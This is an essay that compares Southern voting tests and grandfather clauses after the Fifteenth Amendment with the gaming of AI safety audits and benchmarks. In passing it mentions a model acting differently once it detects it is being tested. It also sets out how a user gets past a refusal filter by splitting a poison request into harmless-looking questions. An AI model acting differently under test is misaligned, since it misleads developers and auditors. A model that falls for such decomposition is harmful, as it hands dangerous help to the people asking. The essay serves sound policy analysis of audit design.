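# Neutral rules that defeat a ban: voting tests after the Fifteenth Amendment and AI audit criteria

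## What the Fifteenth Amendment forbade, and what AI audit criteria are for

Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution has forbidden states to deny the vote on account of race. Between 1890 and 1908, eight Southern states rewrote their voting rules. The new rules variously required applicants to read, own property, pay a tax or satisfy a local official. None of them mentioned race, but most Black men in those states lost the vote. Historians call this disfranchisement. Such rules are facially neutral, meaning that their wording does not mention the ground that a ban forbids, whatever their aim or effect.

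Regulators, customers and developers who want to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe or fair face a related difficulty. They cannot observe safety directly, so they set a condition that someone can check, such as a test score or a signed report. A developer can meet that condition while the system stays unsafe. The voting laws are an unusually well-recorded case of states keeping to the letter of a ban while defeating it, and the drafters' speeches show that they meant to. How far the case applies to AI depends first on what the Amendment forbade and what an audit criterion is for.

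### One forbidden ground

The Fifteenth Amendment is two sentences long. The first bars the national government and the states from denying or abridging citizens' right to vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude", that is, past enslavement. The second gives Congress power to enforce the ban by "appropriate legislation". Congress passed the text on February 26, 1869, and the states completed ratification on February 3, 1870, according to the National Constitution Center's *15th Amendment*.

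Because of the words "on account of," the amendment rules out only one kind of reason for turning a citizen away and leaves every other reason to the states, which had always set their own qualifications for voters. Senator Frederick Frelinghuysen of New Jersey considered it an advantage of the draft that states could go on discriminating by sex, age, property and education.

The ban worked at once against rules that named race. Black men in the South already had the vote under the First Reconstruction Act of 1867, in which Congress set terms for the defeated states, but seventeen Northern and border states still excluded Black men, as the legal scholar Travis Crum notes in *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment* (2024). Ratification ended that exclusion. The Supreme Court later explained that where a state constitution limited the vote to white men, the Amendment annulled the word "white".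 Rules about reading or land contained no such word, so the Amendment could not annul them in the same way.

### The wider drafts of 1869

Congress saw the gap and debated it for weeks. The Constitution Annotated's *Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a chapter of the official commentary on the Constitution, divides the members into three groups. Some opposed any federal guarantee, some wanted all men to have the vote with no education or property tests, and some were willing to settle for a ban on racial qualifications alone. The third group won with difficulty.

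In the House, George Boutwell of Massachusetts introduced a narrow draft on January 11. John Bingham and Samuel Shellabarger, both of Ohio, wanted to give the vote to every adult male citizen, with a few exceptions. Bingham warned that a ban limited to three grounds would let states set up an "aristocracy of property", or of intellect or religious sect. Shellabarger warned that Southern states could use a literacy test like the one in Massachusetts against Black men. Boutwell offered a compromise clause against education and property tests. James Garfield, the future president, defended education tests, and the clause lost 45 to 95. Shellabarger's draft then lost 61 to 126 and Bingham's 24 to 160, and the House passed the narrow text 150 to 42.

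Senator Oliver Morton of Indiana said that Louisiana and Georgia could write rules to exclude "forty-nine out of every fifty colored men". Senator George Williams of Oregon said that a freehold qualification, a requirement to own land, "would operate equally upon all citizens" but might in practice shut out nine tenths of Black voters. He was describing a facially neutral rule 21 years before Mississippi's convention met.

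Such warnings helped Henry Wilson of Massachusetts get a much wider draft through the Senate, 39 to 16. It barred discrimination by race, color, nativity, property, education or religious creed. The House rejected it, 37 to 133. The Senate went back to a narrow text, but the House then passed a wide draft by Bingham, 140 to 37, covering nativity, property and creed. Bingham said he left education out because the public so strongly supported education tests. Both chambers had now approved a ban on property tests by two-thirds majorities, but they had not agreed on a text. With the session about to end, a conference committee met for three hours and cut the list back to race, color and servitude. Morton accepted this, saying "I will take what I can get". The House approved the compromise by 144 to 44 and the Senate by 39 to 13.

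Rules outside the South strongly influenced the votes. Massachusetts had a literacy test. Rhode Island had a property requirement for naturalized citizens, which fell hardest on the Irish, and politicians on the West Coast wanted a way to keep Chinese immigrants from voting if they ever became citizens. Three quarters of the states had to ratify, and 29 of 37 did, one more than the minimum. Boutwell had called the narrow version all that was "probably safe for us to undertake now", and given these numbers he may well have been right. But to get the amendment passed, its supporters accepted a ban that left in place the devices they had named.

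Crum disputes part of this account. He argues that people at the time understood the Amendment to reach racial proxies as well, meaning traits used in place of race because they tend to go with it. William Stewart of Nevada, who managed the text in the Senate, assured a colleague that states could not disfranchise a man for "anything growing out of that person's condition of servitude", such as having slaves for ancestors. Bingham said something similar in the House. This evidence is real but thin, because Boutwell directly disagreed with Bingham and Boutwell's side won that day's vote. Crum also grants that the framers did not expect to strike down neutral rules merely because those rules hit Black voters harder, or even because a legislature hoped they would. But the framers did assume even-handed enforcement. So even on Crum's broad reading, the Amendment allowed a literacy test that officials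 applied alike to everyone and forbade one that they applied only to Black applicants.

### How *Reese* narrowed enforcement

Within months, Congress used its enforcement power to pass the Enforcement Act of 1870, which made it a crime for officials or private persons to obstruct voting. The Act's first major test came from a city election in Kentucky. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Reese*, state law required voters to pay a capitation tax, a fixed sum per person. Two election inspectors refused to accept the vote of William Garner, a Black citizen, and federal prosecutors charged them under the third and fourth sections of the Act.

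The inspectors won in *United States v. Reese Et Al*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1876. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the Amendment "does not confer the right of suffrage upon any one". It gave citizens a right to be exempt from racial discrimination in voting. Before 1870 a state could exclude people from voting by race, just as it could by age, property or education, and the Amendment forbade exclusion by race. Congress could therefore punish a wrongful refusal of a vote only when race was the reason.

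The prosecution then failed because of the statute's wording. The first two sections mentioned race. The third punished inspectors who wrongfully refused a vote, and the fourth punished anyone who hindered a voter by force, bribery or other unlawful means, but neither repeated the reference to race. The government asked the Court to carry the racial limit over from the earlier sections. Waite declined, writing that to supply the missing words would be "to make a new law, not to enforce an old one" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *State Action; Tenth Amendment v. Fourteenth Amendment; Incorporation*). The Court struck down both sections as applied to state elections.

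The decision did not declare the inspectors' conduct lawful or bar Congress from ever punishing it. But it left voting rights hard to enforce, because the Amendment reached too few rules to stop evasion, and the penal law written to back it up failed in court for covering too many acts. Congress repealed most of its enforcement legislation in 1894.

### From violence to constitutions, 1870 to 1908

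Richard Pildes recounts in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000) that turnout among Black men approached 90 percent in many elections during Reconstruction, the period of federal control after the Civil War. About 2,000 Black men held public office during the same period. Even after federal troops withdrew in 1877, two thirds of adult Black men voted in the presidential election of 1880, and half voted in important governors' races in the 1890s.

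The Democratic Party, then the party of white rule in the South, worked against this for years by other means. Its supporters killed and threatened voters; at Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, a white force massacred at least 105 Black people who had surrendered. Officials stuffed ballot boxes, drew districts to dilute Black votes and passed laws that reduced voter registration. But between 1869 and 1900 the House of Representatives, which judges the elections of its own members, set aside more than 30 Southern results because of fraud, violence or intimidation, and sometimes seated the losing candidate. By 1896, however, the House was making clear that it would not act on challenges to the new state constitutions. The party therefore had reason to prefer written rules to fraud and violence, since they could achieve the same result with less interference from Washington.

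Mississippi went first, with a constitutional convention in 1890. South Carolina held one in 1895, Louisiana in 1898, Alabama in 1901 and Virginia in 1902. North Carolina amended its existing constitution in 1900, as did Texas in 1902 and Georgia in 1908.

The drafters were open about their purpose. The president of the Alabama convention told its delegates that their task was, "within the limits imposed by the Federal Constitution, to establish white supremacy". In South Carolina, Senator Benjamin Tillman told the delegates of 1895 that the new literacy test was a way to take from Black citizens "every ballot that we can under the laws of our national government". *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that upheld the Voting Rights Act, quotes him at length. Tillman was just as open about the earlier methods when he told the United States Senate, "We stuffed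 ballot boxes. We shot them".

Both men mentioned the federal limit along with the aim. They used the Amendment to work out which words to leave out, and they meant to go as far as they could within it. According to Pildes, the convention leaders, mostly from the wealthy, landowning wing of the Democratic Party, also wanted to stop poor whites who might support rival parties from voting. They were less open about this aim, and promised that no white man would lose his vote.

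In Alabama, 181,471 Black men were eligible to vote in 1900. After the new constitution took effect, about 3,000 were on the rolls.

### Evaluations, audits and criteria

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether a chatbot can talk a beginner through making a poison. Others measure what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses such a request. Still others measure what happens to people when an organization uses the system, such as whether hiring software passes over qualified women.

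An audit covers more than a test. An auditor gathers evidence about a system or its developer and reports whether the evidence meets a given standard. That evidence may include evaluation scores, training records, security arrangements and interviews with staff. Some auditors work for the developer, some for an outside firm that the developer pays, and some for a public authority.

An audit criterion is a stated condition that an AI system or its developer must meet to pass, such as "the model refuses at least 99 percent of the requests in this test set" or "the company has published a risk assessment". A criterion's purpose is the property or outcome people adopted it to secure, for example a low risk of serious harm. With a limited number of checks, an auditor can determine whether a criterion is met on a given day, but whether its purpose is achieved depends on what the system does later,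 with people outside the audit.

A model can pass a test perfectly and still comply with many dangerous requests, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A model that complies with 3 in every 1,000 such requests would still get that perfect score about 5 percent of the time, since 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. If the public then sent that model ten million dangerous requests in a year, it would comply with about 30,000 of them. Even this estimate is favorable, because it assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. If real users phrase their requests in ways the evaluator never thought of, the test score may be a very poor measure of how often the model refuses them.

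Psychologists, who ran into the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A criterion based on a test with poor construct validity can be fully met without achieving its purpose.

### Matching the parts

The voting laws and AI audits have enough structure in common to set side by side.

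| Part | Voting laws, 1890–1908 | AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | The Fifteenth Amendment: no denial of the vote on account of race | A law, contract or public commitment: for example, no release of a system with a high risk of serious harm, or no use of software that discriminates |
| The bound party | The state | The developer, or the employer that uses the system |
| The neutral rule | A reading test, a tax or a property requirement | An audit criterion, such as a score on a named test |
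| The examiner | The registrar, the local official who decided whether an applicant qualified | The evaluator or auditor who judges the system |
| Those harmed | Black citizens, and many poor white ones, whom the rules kept from voting | Users, job applicants or the wider public |

The match in the bottom row is looser than it looks. Voting tests harmed the people who failed them, but an AI test harms third parties when a system passes that should have failed.

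People also use "gaming an audit" to mean at least three different things. One is a developer writing a weak criterion for itself. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. Suppose the real danger is that a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. If the company tests textbook chemistry instead, or sets the threshold for action so high that no model it plans to build will reach it, then every later audit against that framework can be scrupulous and still worthless. This kind of gaming is the most similar to the Southern conventions, where the people bound by the ban wrote the rules.

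In other cases a regulator, a standards body or a customer writes the criterion, and the developer meets it in a way unrelated to its purpose. The developer might train the model on leaked test questions, submit one version for testing and release another, or run the test ten times and report the best score. The states were in much the same position with the Fifteenth Amendment. Congress had drafted the ban, and the state conventions met it by writing voting tests that did not mention race. Because the conventions wrote those tests themselves, they fit both kinds of case.

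A model can also pass a test without having the property being tested, even when nobody cheats. The answers may have been in its training data, so that a high score reflects memory rather than skill. Or the model may respond to signs that it is being tested and act differently outside the test, which misleads the developer as badly as the auditor. The voting laws offer much less guidance here, because the delegates in Alabama and South Carolina knew exactly what their tests were for. Having an independent body write the criteria is an obvious remedy when a developer sets itself an easy test, but it doesn't fix a test that fails to measure what everyone involved sincerely wants to know.

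## Testing a trait that stands in for another

The Southern conventions needed rules that would separate Black men from white men without naming either group, so they tested for proxies, traits that were more common in one group than in the other. AI audits also depend on proxies. The voting laws show how many voters a proxy can exclude even when officials apply it honestly.

### Four stand-ins for race

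Mississippi's 1890 constitution combined several proxies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) reprints the text. A voter had to have lived in the state for two years and in his election district for one. By February 1 of the election year, he had to have paid all his taxes for the previous two years, and he had to show the election officer proof. A conviction for any of nine crimes also disqualified him: theft, burglary, arson, bigamy, forgery, embezzlement, perjury, bribery, or getting money or goods by deception. From 1892, he also had to be able to read any section of the state constitution, or satisfy an official that he could understand or interpret it when it was read to him.

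In a case about the poll tax, Mississippi's supreme court wrote that the state's constitutional convention had "swept the field of expedients" to obstruct Black voting within the limits of federal law. Since federal law protected the race, "the convention discriminates against its characteristics", and also against "the offences to which its criminal members are prone". The state judges described Black Mississippians as landless, "migratory within narrow limits" and inclined to "furtive offences, rather than the robust crimes of the whites". This racist description matches the rules almost item by item. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted it and still upheld the rules, because their wording did not discriminate.

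The residence rule kept people who moved often from voting. A farm tenant who went to work for a new landlord across a district line lost his vote for a year, even if he had moved only a few miles.

The poll tax, a fixed sum per person, was hardest on people with little cash. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970*, put the usual charge at one to two dollars a year, or about $30 to $60 in 2022 money. A man had to pay months before the election and keep the receipt, and in some states he also owed for every year he had missed. Mississippi's legal code did not let officials seize and sell property to collect the tax. That is odd for a tax meant to raise money, but it makes sense if lawmakers were happy for poor men not to pay.

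The list of crimes leaves out murder, rape and assault, so a convicted killer who had served his sentence could vote, while a man with one conviction for petty theft never could. The state also had some control over who got a criminal record. Gray and Jenkins cite figures showing that nonwhite people made up 2 percent of Alabama's prisoners in 1850, when slavery kept most Black people out of the prison system, and 74 percent by 1870.

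Reading was the best-known proxy and the one with the clearest numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Katzenbach* that more than two thirds of Black adults were illiterate in each of seven Southern states in 1890, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. The states had done much to create this gap. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read or write. After the war, they quickly segregated their public schools, and free public education in the South had barely begun.

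### What an honest literacy test does

Suppose a county has 1,000 Black men and 1,000 white men of voting age, and an official gives them all the same simple reading test and marks it fairly. If a third of the Black men and three quarters of the white men can read, about 333 Black men and 750 white men pass.

| | Black men | White men | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
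| Pass | 333 | 750 | 31% |
| Fail | 667 | 250 | 73% |

The rule does not mention race and the official has no prejudice, but white voters now outnumber Black voters by more than two to one. Since the 1890 figures were "more than two thirds" and "less than a quarter", such a test would leave an electorate that was at most about 31 percent Black.

A convention that wanted white supremacy would still be unhappy with this result. The 333 remaining Black voters could decide any election in which white voters split, and a quarter of the white men have lost the vote, although convention leaders had promised that none would. A harder test removes more Black voters but also more white ones. No level of difficulty solves both problems, which is why the drafters wanted exemptions.

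Louisiana's convention delegates estimated how many Black and white men their voting test would exclude. *The Louisiana Story*, a chapter of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting* (1961), quotes one delegate who wrote that the test had to be high enough "to bar the Negro effectively", and that Louisiana's was much higher than any other state's. Applicants had to read and write, know the facts that entitled them to vote, and work out dates. The delegate reported estimates that no more than 10 percent of Black men of voting age would pass. A man who failed could still qualify by owning enough property, which would save 5,000 or 6,000 illiterate white men and about 1,000 Black men. Even so, the rules would exclude between 20,000 and 40,000 white voters. He settled on 30,000, and said the convention thought this was too many to exclude, even to disfranchise more than 100,000 Black men.

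His ratio is roughly 30 white men excluded for every 100 Black men. In the imaginary county, it is about 37 for every 100 (250 to 667). The delegates understood their proxy well, including that it would exclude some white men.

Voter registration in Mississippi fell far more unevenly than an honest reading test can explain. Pildes reports that the state had 189,884 Black and 118,890 white registered voters just before the 1890 convention. By 1892 it had 8,615 Black and 68,127 white registered voters. White registration had fallen to 57 percent of its earlier level and Black registration to less than 5 percent, although perhaps a third of Black men could read. Other rules, and the officials who applied them, must account for much of the difference.

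### Louisiana's rolls before and after 1898

Louisiana counted registered voters by race, so its records offer a rare chance to see when the fall came. The official figures below appear in *The Louisiana Story* and in a long historical review by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (1963).

| Date | Black voters | White voters | Black share |
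|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 | 50% |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 | 44% |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 | 15% |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 | 4% |

By the time Louisiana's constitutional convention opened on February 8, 1898, Black registration had already fallen by 90 percent in a single year. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* attributes the drop to voting laws that the Democratic legislature had passed in the two years before. These laws did not mention race either, and they also removed more than half of the white voters. The state asked voters whether to hold a convention only after these removals, and those who remained approved it by 36,178 to 7,578.

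The new constitution made everyone register again, under its education and property tests and its exemptions. Between January 1898 and March 1900 the rolls lost another 7,582 Black voters and gained 51,304 white ones. Earlier laws had already excluded most of Louisiana's Black voters, so the usual account, which credits the constitution with disfranchising them, has the order slightly wrong. The constitution made the exclusion permanent and let white men back onto the rolls. By 1910 only 730 Black voters remained, less than half a percent of the state's adult Black men.

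Pildes notes that historians consider the early rolls inflated, probably because officials padded them to hide ballot-box stuffing. The historian J. Morgan Kousser calculated that in January 1897 the white rolls held 103 percent of the white men old enough to vote, so some of the names that vanished that year had never belonged to real voters. But padding cannot explain most of the fall in registration. Even if a third of the Black names were false, the number of real Black voters would still have dropped from about 87,000 to under 13,000.

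### How much each device contributed

States usually adopted several of these rules within a few years, while white Democrats were also using violence and fraud. This makes it hard to tell how much effect any one rule had, and the two main attempts to measure it reached conflicting results.

Gray and Jenkins collected the results of presidential and governors' elections in every state from 1870 to 1970. They compared each state's turnout in years with and without a given rule, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national swings from year to year. In the South, turnout was about 18 percentage points lower under a poll tax, about 10 points lower under laws that kept people from voting after they had served a sentence, and about 8 points lower under literacy tests. Outside the South, literacy tests made almost no difference. States did not adopt these rules at random, so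 Gray and Jenkins call their findings suggestive and don't claim to have fully established cause and effect.

In a draft paper, *Disenfranchisement*, Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024) used county election results from ten Southern states, mostly from 1876 to 1912. Nobody recorded turnout by race, so they inferred it. If turnout fell more in counties with many Black residents than in counties with few after a state passed a new law, and there was no similar change in states without such a law, the law probably kept Black men from voting. They estimated that a state's first disfranchising law lowered turnout by 16 to 22 percentage points more in an all-Black county than in an all-white one.

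Jones and colleagues then separated poll taxes and literacy tests from an earlier group of laws about the ballot itself. Some of these laws made voters put separate ballots for different offices into as many as eight boxes, and one misplaced ballot spoiled them all. Others banned party symbols and colors, or any help with reading. The ballot laws lowered turnout by 15 to 24 points more in an all-Black county than in an all-white one. The difference for poll taxes and literacy tests was about 5 points, which could be chance. Jones and colleagues think that the later laws had less effect because so few Black men were still voting by then, and that they mainly served to make the exclusion permanent.

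Their data also show how far turnout fell without any new rule. In 1876 turnout in Mississippi averaged about 75 percent, even in counties where most eligible voters were Black. By 1884, years before the convention, it was falling fastest in those counties. One of their simpler models suggests that about four and a half years of violence, fraud and other informal pressure had as much effect as one disfranchising law, though they hesitate to rely on that estimate.

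One study estimates the fall in overall turnout over a century, including the decades when states were repealing their poll taxes, while the other estimates the gap between Black and white turnout when the laws were new. The Louisiana figures fit Jones and colleagues' result better, since the collapse there came before the poll tax and the literacy test. But that result doesn't show that literacy was a weak proxy, because the ballot laws were also a kind of reading test. A man who could not read was very likely to spoil an eight-box ballot.

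Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that in the 1950s Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in Louisiana parishes (counties) where registrars made applicants interpret the constitution, with little effect on white registration. A fixed reading test could not have been so selective, because it would not have let officials choose whom to fail.

### A fair test after unequal schools

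A literacy test can do harm even when officials run it fairly. The Supreme Court considered this issue in *Gaston County, North Carolina v. United States* (1969). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended literacy tests in places with low registration or turnout, and Gaston County sued to reinstate its test. The county had to prove that, during the previous five years, the test had not had the purpose or effect of denying the vote on account of race.

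The county had a reasonable case on the narrow question of how it ran its test. It had re-registered all its voters in 1962, and its registrars asked applicants only to copy one of three sentences from the state constitution. The Court accepted that the county had done this fairly and impartially.

The government's evidence was about schools. Nearly half of the county's adults had been of school age between 1908 and 1929. In those years Black teachers earned 20 to 50 percent as much as white teachers. In 1919, 98 percent of the white teachers but only 5 percent of the Black teachers qualified for a regular state certificate. The other Black teachers held what a state report called "the lowest permit issued to any teacher in the State". Black children were much more likely to attend one-room wooden schools without desks. In reply the county offered one witness, a Black high school principal,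 who said that its schools could teach any child to read well enough to pass. He had arrived in 1932, long after many of the adults in question had left school.

Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that "impartial" use of the test would only "perpetuate these inequities in a different form". The county had given Black children worse schooling and now proposed to deny them the vote as adults because of what they had not learned. Equal schools in 1969 would help the children then enrolled, but not their parents.

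A lower-court judge had objected that under this reasoning no Southern state could ever get its test back, because all of them had run segregated schools. The judge thought Congress would surely have said so if it had intended that result. Harlan answered that the Court was relying on evidence about this county's schools, and that another county could try to show that segregation had made no real difference to its adults' ability to pass. In practice, few could have hoped to show this. The Court left open what would happen if a government had done nothing to cause the gap.

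The case is relevant to audits because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test exactly as written, without cheating or favoritism, and still not know whether the score reflects what the test is supposed to measure.

### Safety scores that track capability

AI researchers measure most properties of a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some are meant to measure safety, but their scores may mostly reflect general capability, meaning how good a model is across knowledge and reasoning tasks. If so, a developer could raise its safety score just by building a bigger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem and tried to measure it in *Safetywashing*.

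The researchers took the scores of a few dozen models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the benchmarks to count equally, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. They used this sum as each model's capability score. It captured about 71 percent of the variation among chat models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and checked how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and zero would mean no relation.

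Two of the benchmarks were common measures of "alignment", in the sense of giving people the answers they want. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another language model grades, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models and vote. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent, lower than MT-Bench's correlation with general capability. Scores on both alignment benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training.

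These figures come from models of the Llama-3 and Mixtral generation, which newer ones have long since overtaken. The two benchmarks are also easy to criticize, since both measure whether an answer is pleasing or useful, and cleverer models can be expected to do better. Still, Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many of the safety benchmarks they examined, and concluded that it was hard to predict which ones would have them. Some developers were also presenting alignment work of this kind as safety research.

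A correlation does not have to be high to matter. In the imaginary county, the correlation between being white and passing the reading test is about 42 percent, just above the 40 percent that Ren and colleagues treat as low, yet the test cuts the Black share of the electorate from 50 to 31 percent.

Capability and safety can also improve together for good reasons. Ren and colleagues grant that a more capable system is less likely to cause accidents through simple mistakes. But it could also do more harm if someone misused it. If scores on an audit criterion meant to limit misuse rise with capability, the criterion may give higher scores to more dangerous systems.

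Later work treats this as part of the wider problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They warn that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the property it is supposed to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and badly grounded policy. They call for better standards and offer a checklist for benchmark designers. Researchers have also begun trying to measure the problem, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

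### Meeting a refusal rate

A model can meet a reasonable-sounding criterion and still give harmful help. Suppose a regulator requires that a model refuse at least 99 percent of harmful requests, and an evaluator tests this with 1,000 blunt requests for help making a poison. The developer trains its model to refuse any request that names a dangerous substance or states a wish to hurt someone. The model refuses 995 of the 1,000 requests and passes.

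A user who wants the poison then splits the job into eight ordinary-looking questions about equipment, temperatures, storage and so on. None names the substance or the aim, and the model answers each one 90 percent of the time. The chance that it answers all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. If the user rewords and retries each question once, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of an answer rises to 99 percent per question and to 0.99^8, or about 92 percent, for all eight. A model with a 99.5 percent refusal rate therefore gives complete help to a persistent user about nine times in ten.

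The same training also blocks people who mean no harm. Suppose 1,000 nurses, farmers and crime writers ask questions that happen to name a dangerous substance, and the model refuses 250 of them. Like the 250 white men who failed the reading test, they are blocked by a proxy that was aimed at other people. They are the developer's customers, so they will complain, and the developer will want a way to let them through. The regulator's criterion does not count these refusals, so a model that refused every request would score 100 percent.

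None of this requires bad faith. The criterion measures how the model reacts to certain wording and is meant to keep people from getting dangerous help.

### Telling a usable proxy from a misleading one

A developer could rightly reply that every test uses a proxy. A driving test samples half an hour of driving to predict years of it. A regulator that rejected all proxies would have nothing to test, and would have to trust developers or forbid their products. Even reading tests for voters had a defense in their day. Reformers outside the South argued that voters who could read would be better informed, and Gray and Jenkins found that the tests there barely changed turnout. The same kind of rule did far more harm where the law had kept one race from learning to read and officials meant to keep that race from voting.

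So a more useful test of a proxy is whether it still predicts the outcome when the obvious rival explanation is held constant. We can't tell this from its wording or from how sensible it sounds. For a safety benchmark, the rival explanation is usually capability. An evaluator can take several models of about equal capability and check whether the ones with better safety scores give less dangerous help in a more realistic trial. If they don't, the score adds nothing to what a capability test would have shown. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which takes little effort and would expose the worst cases. They also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good; random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

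A proxy also has to keep working once people have a reason to satisfy it. Refusing blunt requests may accompany real caution in models whose developers never trained for the test. Once a regulator makes refusal a condition of release, developers will train for it directly, and it can stop being a sign of caution. A criterion closer to the outcome is harder to meet without making the model safer. In the poison example, the evaluator could give testers the whole task, let them ask the model anything, and compare how far they got with and without it. This would still be a proxy, because paid testers are not poisoners and the evaluator would stop them before they made a real poison. It would also cost much more than counting refusals. But splitting up the questions would no longer get around the test, since the testers would do that themselves.

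Finally, whoever writes the rule has to estimate its errors in both directions before adopting it. Louisiana's delegates estimated how many men of each race their test would exclude, decided that 30,000 white men were too many, and changed the rule. A regulator can do the same for a safety criterion by first trying it on models whose faults are known and counting how many dangerous ones pass and how many harmless ones fail.

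## Exemptions fixed by date or status

To deal with the 30,000 white men, Louisiana's convention kept its tests hard and exempted the men it wanted to keep as voters. The exemption depended on a date and on ancestry, and such rules became known as grandfather clauses. The phrase now covers any exemption for people or things that already had some status before a new rule, including exemptions in AI laws for systems already on sale.

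### Louisiana's clause, step by step

History Matters, a teaching website, reprints the voting article of Louisiana's 1898 constitution. Section 5 excused three groups from both the reading test and its alternative, owning property assessed at $300 or more:

- men who could vote in any state on January 1, 1867, or earlier
- their sons and grandsons who were at least 21 when the convention adopted the constitution, on May 12, 1898
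- foreign-born men who had become citizens before January 1, 1898

Congress gave Black men in the South the vote in March 1867, two months after the chosen date. Before then, only a few Northern states had let Black men vote.

To claim the exemption, a man had to have lived in Louisiana for five years and had to register by August 31, 1898, which gave him about three and a half months. Registrars kept a separate list of these men, noted whether each one claimed as a voter, a son or a grandson, and filed sworn copies with the state and the local court. Men on the list were permanently exempt from the education and property rules. Anyone who missed the deadline was "forever denied the right" to claim. A white youth who was 20 in May 1898 could not claim the exemption, so it would end when the last man on the list died.

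Very few Black men got through. 64 Parishes puts the number at 111, all of whom declared that their fathers were white voters.

*The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (Medina, 2015) describes an earlier proposal that would have limited the vote to men who were voters on January 1, 1868. The convention rejected it as a plain violation of the Fifteenth Amendment, then used a similar date to decide who was exempt from a neutral test. About a quarter of the delegates voted against the exemption, most because they doubted that it was constitutional.

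If the clause had been meant to treat existing voters fairly by letting them keep the vote under the new rules, as a defender could have argued, it would have exempted everyone on the rolls in 1898. Medina tells the story of David Ryanes, a former slave of about sixty who had been registered to vote in Louisiana for thirty years. He could read and write a little, but not well enough to fill in the form, and he owned no property. The clause did not exempt him, though it allowed a white man of 21 who had never voted to register because of his grandfather.

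Ryanes sued in 1902. His lawyer offered the convention's journal as evidence of what the delegates had wanted. The judge, John St. Paul, had been a delegate, and he refused to consider the journal. Ernest Kruttschnitt, who had presided over the convention, was one of the opposing lawyers. St. Paul tried the case and ruled against Ryanes on the same day, and the state supreme court then decided it had no power to hear an appeal about political rights.

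### How an exemption lets the test get harder

If the imaginary county exempts all white men from its reading test, the 250 who failed get their votes back.

| | Black voters | White voters | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Reading test | 333 | 750 | 31% |
| Reading test, white men exempt | 333 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Harder test, white men exempt | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

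By itself, the exemption lowers the Black share by only six points. Its larger effect is that the drafters can make the test as hard as they like without losing any white votes, because white men are exempt. The last row shows this effect, using the Louisiana delegates' estimate that at most 10 percent of Black men would pass their test.

The same thing could happen with a new AI safety test. If the test exempts established developers' products, those developers lose their main reason to oppose it when it is unreasonable, and may even welcome it as an obstacle to competitors.

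### Soldiers, property owners and later descendants

North Carolina used the same 1867 date but covered all lineal descendants and kept registration open until December 1, 1908, according to the text in the online collection 50 Constitutions. Voters approved the amendment in 1900, so a white boy who was 13 that summer could still register under it when he turned 21.

Alabama's 1901 constitution based an exemption on military service. Under a temporary plan in force through December 20, 1902, adult male descendants of Confederate soldiers could register. The University of Alabama School of Law explains that the convention included this "fighting grandfather" clause to placate white voters in the north of the state. The plan also let men "of good character" register, which left registrars to decide who qualified.

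An exemption based on military service looks more legitimate than one based on a date alone, because states reward veterans in many ordinary ways. But gratitude to a soldier does not justify exempting his grandson from a voting test, and very few Black Alabamians had an ancestor who had fought for the Confederacy.

South Carolina's 1895 constitution let a man who could not read qualify by owning property assessed at $300 or more, if he had paid the taxes on it. Louisiana used the same figure. This exemption let in more Black voters than the others did. Louisiana's delegates expected it to qualify one Black man for every five or six white men. But it was the easiest exemption to defend, because property tests were older than the Fifteenth Amendment and Congress had deliberately left them lawful.

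### Oklahoma and *Guinn v. United States*

Oklahoma joined the Union in 1907 with no literacy test. In 1910 it amended its constitution to require every voter to be able to read and write any section of it. The amendment exempted anyone who could vote "under any form of government" or lived in a foreign nation on or before January 1, 1866, along with their lineal descendants. Unlike Louisiana, Oklahoma set no registration deadline, so descendants could claim the exemption indefinitely.

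Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *American Constitutionalism* that only 57 of the 55,684 Black residents of Oklahoma in 1900, about one in a thousand, met the 1866 standard. At that rate, fewer than one of the 667 Black men who failed the test in the imaginary county would be exempt.

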